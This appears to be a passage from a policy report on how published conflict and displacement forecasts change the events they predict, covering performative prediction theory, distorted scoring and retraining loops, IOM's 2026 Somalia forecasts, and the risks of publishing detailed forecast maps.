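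The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect ruined economic forecasting. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that any published forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a country's risk of war is 30 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough diplomacy to lower the risk by half a point. A forecast of 30 percent would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 15 percent, but a forecast of 20 percent would be right because it would lower the risk to 20 percent.

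This works only if the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the risk is 30 percent if governments do nothing, and they halve it by acting only when the forecast is above 25 percent. Any forecast above 25 percent then leads to a risk of 15 percent, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 30 percent, so no forecast can match the resulting risk. A trigger that releases money at a fixed threshold creates this kind of jump.

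*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that, over many cases, forecasters can still find probabilities that are well calibrated even though they influence events. The paper adds that such forecasts aren't always desirable. If forecasts of a 60 percent chance of war frightened both sides into arming, and war followed in 60 percent of those cases, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but would have done great harm.

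### Documented effects and feared ones

Some of the clearest examples come from outside war. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that price estimates on the American property website Zillow directly affect what houses sell for.

A conflict forecast could defeat itself by prompting action that prevents the predicted violence, but there is evidence for only parts of this process. Peacekeepers reduce violence in some places, and a forecast could lead governments to send them. In the best-known case, Macedonia in the 1990s, a warning led to action and no war followed, but peace may have been likely there anyway.

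A warning from people has also helped to start a war. In May 1967, Soviet officials falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and found no sign of a buildup, but Egypt still moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June. Egypt and Israel had other reasons to fight, and the warning was an intelligence report rather than a model's forecast.

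A model's forecast could do the same. GESDA's *Predictive peacebuilding*, from a Swiss foundation that studies emerging science, suggests that a prediction of war could make people flee, raising the tensions that lead to war. Marwala, in *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, warns that a misunderstood forecast could escalate a crisis. Neither source gives an actual case of this happening.

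There is better evidence for a milder effect. The UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM) reports research finding that the availability of aid influences where displaced people go in Somalia. If agencies send food to a district because a model expects 10,000 people to arrive there, more people may come for the food, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

### Why a successful warning looks like an exaggeration

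Suppose a model gives each of ten countries a 30 percent risk of war this year, and that this is exactly right if nobody acts. Without action, the expected number of wars is three. If governments act in all ten countries and halve the risk, it falls to 1.5. The table compares the two situations and scores a rival model that gave each country a 15 percent risk.

| | Nobody acts | Governments act in all ten |
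|---|---|---|
| True risk in each country | 30% | 15% |
| Wars expected | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of no more than one war | 15% | 54% |
| Expected Brier score of the 30% forecast (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Expected Brier score of the 15% forecast | 0.233 | 0.128 |

If governments act, there will probably be no more than one war, and the model will seem to have overestimated the danger. The rival model will probably score better even though it underestimated the danger, so a ministry that chose between them by their scores would choose the wrong one.

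Retraining can turn this misleading score into a dangerous forecast. If the developers train the model on that year's results without including the action in the data, it will estimate a 15 percent risk for similar countries. A ministry that acts only above 20 percent will then do nothing, and the true risk will return to 30 percent. After three more wars, retraining will raise the forecast again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle in machine learning generally, where a model's predictions change the environment that produces its next training data.

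Real models would learn this more slowly, because they train on decades of data and ten new cases change little. Governments also ignore most warnings, so the effect on today's conflict models is probably small. It would grow if more governments acted on forecasts, and if developers continuously retrained their models, as SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) proposes.

Action that reduces violence can make a model's forecasts look worse than they were, even when the forecasts did not prompt the action. *The Currents of Conflict* tests a model that learns only from past violence. The model's false alarms increased in north-eastern Nigeria as fighting there declined. The jihadist group Boko Haram had retreated in 2015 after an offensive by Nigeria and its neighbours. The paper argues that the long-term risk remained, so resources sent to the flagged areas might not have been wasted.

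Past prevention also affects what a forecast means. A model trained on history estimates the risk of war given the usual amount of mediation, aid and peacekeeping. A minister deciding whether to act needs to know the risk if everyone does nothing. If outsiders usually help countries like Kessara, that risk is higher than the 6 percent forecast.

### Recording what governments did

Developers can correct for preventive action only if someone records it. For each country, officials should record what was done, when, where and at what cost. They should also record whether the forecast prompted the action, since a mediator's visit that was already planned isn't an effect of the forecast. They should do this before they know the outcome, because afterwards they will be tempted to claim credit for peace.

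Researchers can then compare countries where governments acted with similar ones where they didn't. If ten countries with a 30 percent forecast get help and ten others with the same forecast get none, we should expect about 1.5 wars in the first group and three in the second, provided the model is correct and help halves the risk. But governments don't choose countries at random, so this comparison has the same selection problem as studies of mediation. And if they act wherever the model gives a high risk, there will be no similar countries left for comparison.

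A lottery would allow a fair comparison between places that receive help and places that don't. When there is money for only half of the eligible places, some will go without help however officials choose. But the study would need about 120 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 30 to 15 percent. That number is realistic for districts receiving cash or food, but not for countries close to war.

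Forecasters can also give two probabilities, such as 30 percent if nobody acts and 15 percent if mediators go. Evaluators would score the first only in countries where nobody acted and the second only where mediators went. The 30 percent forecast from the model in the example would then be scored as accurate instead of appearing too high. The second probability needs particular scrutiny if it comes from the agency that wants to send the mediators.

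People have to supply much of this information because prevention leaves few public records. Conflict datasets record battles and deaths but not, for example, a phone call in which an ambassador persuaded a governor to keep his militia at home. ACLED's CAST uses data on peace talks, according to The Economist, but talks can be secret. A language model could extract such details from diplomatic cables if a government gave it access. Officials would still have to describe conversations that nobody wrote down and say what they would have done without the forecast.

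### The 2026 forecasts for Somalia

IOM's forecasts for Somalia show how hard it is to judge a forecast without such records. On 1 April 2026, the agency published the first forecast from an upgraded set of models. It predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people from their homes over the next three months. On 20 April, Eva Nyaga, an IOM data scientist, told The Economist that the forecast might be only a few percent off.

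In *Somalia Refugees and Internally Displaced People* (2026), the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) later reported about 217,000 new displacements for the same three months. That is 29 percent below the forecast, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same movements.

Successful prevention is an unlikely explanation, because aid was shrinking. The number of people receiving food aid in Somalia fell from 1.1 million in January to about 600,000 in June, mainly for lack of money, according to UN figures in Xinhua's *Climate shocks, insecurity drive displacement in Somalia* (2026). The model's estimate may have been too high, the weather or the fighting may have differed from what it assumed, or monitors may have missed people.

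An earlier version of the model, described in IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Analysis* (2024), learned how displacement in each district had varied with rainfall, violence, food insecurity and other conditions. It then applied those patterns to CAST's conflict forecast and a seasonal climate forecast. Aid was not among the listed inputs, so it could affect the result only indirectly, for example by reducing food insecurity. The model could therefore fail to distinguish a district where the drought was mild from one where food deliveries had let families stay.

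In October, the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the Danish Refugee Council forecast that 874,319 people in Somalia would be displaced by the end of December, 92 percent of them by floods. IOM used the forecast to appeal for early action but had secured only 14.4 percent of the $16.62 million it needed, according to Xinhua's *IOM warns Somalia floods could displace 874,000 people* (2026). Floods displaced just over 17,500 people in October. If the final total is far below the forecast, milder flooding than expected will be a more likely reason than prevention, because most of the appeal had not been funded.

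Even a well-funded response might not make this forecast look too high. IOM wanted to help some people protect their homes and others reach safer ground before the water rose. Those who move may still count as displaced, so a successful evacuation could make the forecast look accurate.

### Crackdowns and exposed communities

A forecast can also harm people by showing a government where to expect trouble. UNDP's Corrado Scognamillo told The Economist that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down early. The article gives no example, so this is an experienced forecast user's expectation rather than a documented effect.

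The forecast could cause harm that its accuracy score doesn't show. Suppose Kessara's president reads that the north is at risk and arrests the governor's supporters. The forecast would look like a false alarm if the arrests frightened everyone else into staying at home, but it would look correct if they provoked fighting that killed 30 people.

Most governments have informants and police reports, so they may learn little from a national risk score. A president could still use it as a respectable excuse for arrests he already wanted to make. A forecast that identifies a district or a group is more dangerous because it can lead police to people they weren't watching.

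A forecast may also direct those who act on it to the wrong people. *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023), a paper for the UN University, describes how the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo simplified the form its staff used to record violent incidents. As a result, many separate Mayi-Mayi militias were recorded under a single category. A model trained on those records could wrongly link unrelated groups.

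A detailed map of where displaced families will arrive helps an aid agency decide where to put water tanks, but an armed group or a trafficker can use it too. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because an attacker needs only a community's location. Albrecht adds that combatants may attack people they suspect of giving information to the UN, especially if they think the information affects where peacekeepers go.

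IOM's public dashboard gave estimates for individual districts in 2024, but IOM published its April forecast for Somalia with reduced geographic detail. The Economist links this reduction to the danger of drawing attention to vulnerable people.

### Whether to publish

One reason to publish forecasts is that outsiders can find mistakes. IOM released an exact number, 304,362, so anyone could compare it with the later count. The VIEWS challenge also depended on teams submitting their forecasts for open scoring. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts about the harm that forecasts can do. They point out that much forecasting happens inside organisations, where outsiders can't easily study it or contest its accuracy.

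People in danger also need forecasts to prepare. A family near the Shabelle River can't use a total for all of Somalia to decide whether to move its animals. Keeping a forecast secret can also give its holder an advantage. Marwala warns that governments with better predictions than their rivals could use those predictions to exploit a conflict instead of preventing it.

The case for restricting forecasts is strongest when they are detailed and concern violence. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest comparing the likely harm from publishing with the likely harm from not publishing. The result can differ between parts of the same forecast. A detailed flood map mostly helps people evacuate, while a map of who will flee from which militia could help the militia find them. An agency could publish the flood map in full and share the other map only with local partners it trusts.

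An agency that restricts a forecast can still have it checked. It could deposit the detailed version with an independent body, which would score it after the forecast period and publish the result. The locations could stay secret for as long as people there were at risk. This would protect them better than immediate publication, but outsiders couldn't correct an error in time.

The organisation that makes a forecast usually decides who sees it. The teams behind VIEWS and Conflictforecast.org publish theirs, ACLED sets terms for access to CAST, and IOM chose how much detail to release for Somalia. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) gives forecasts only for whole countries, which makes it less useful to local officials but also to attackers.

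Albrecht wants UN member states to develop common procedures, including trials in a controlled setting before a model is approved for wider use, much as regulators require for new medicines. He also expects the people affected to demand a say in how forecasts are made and who bears the burden of acting on them. They have good reason to, since they could be harmed if an armed group obtains a forecast map or if they never receive one themselves.
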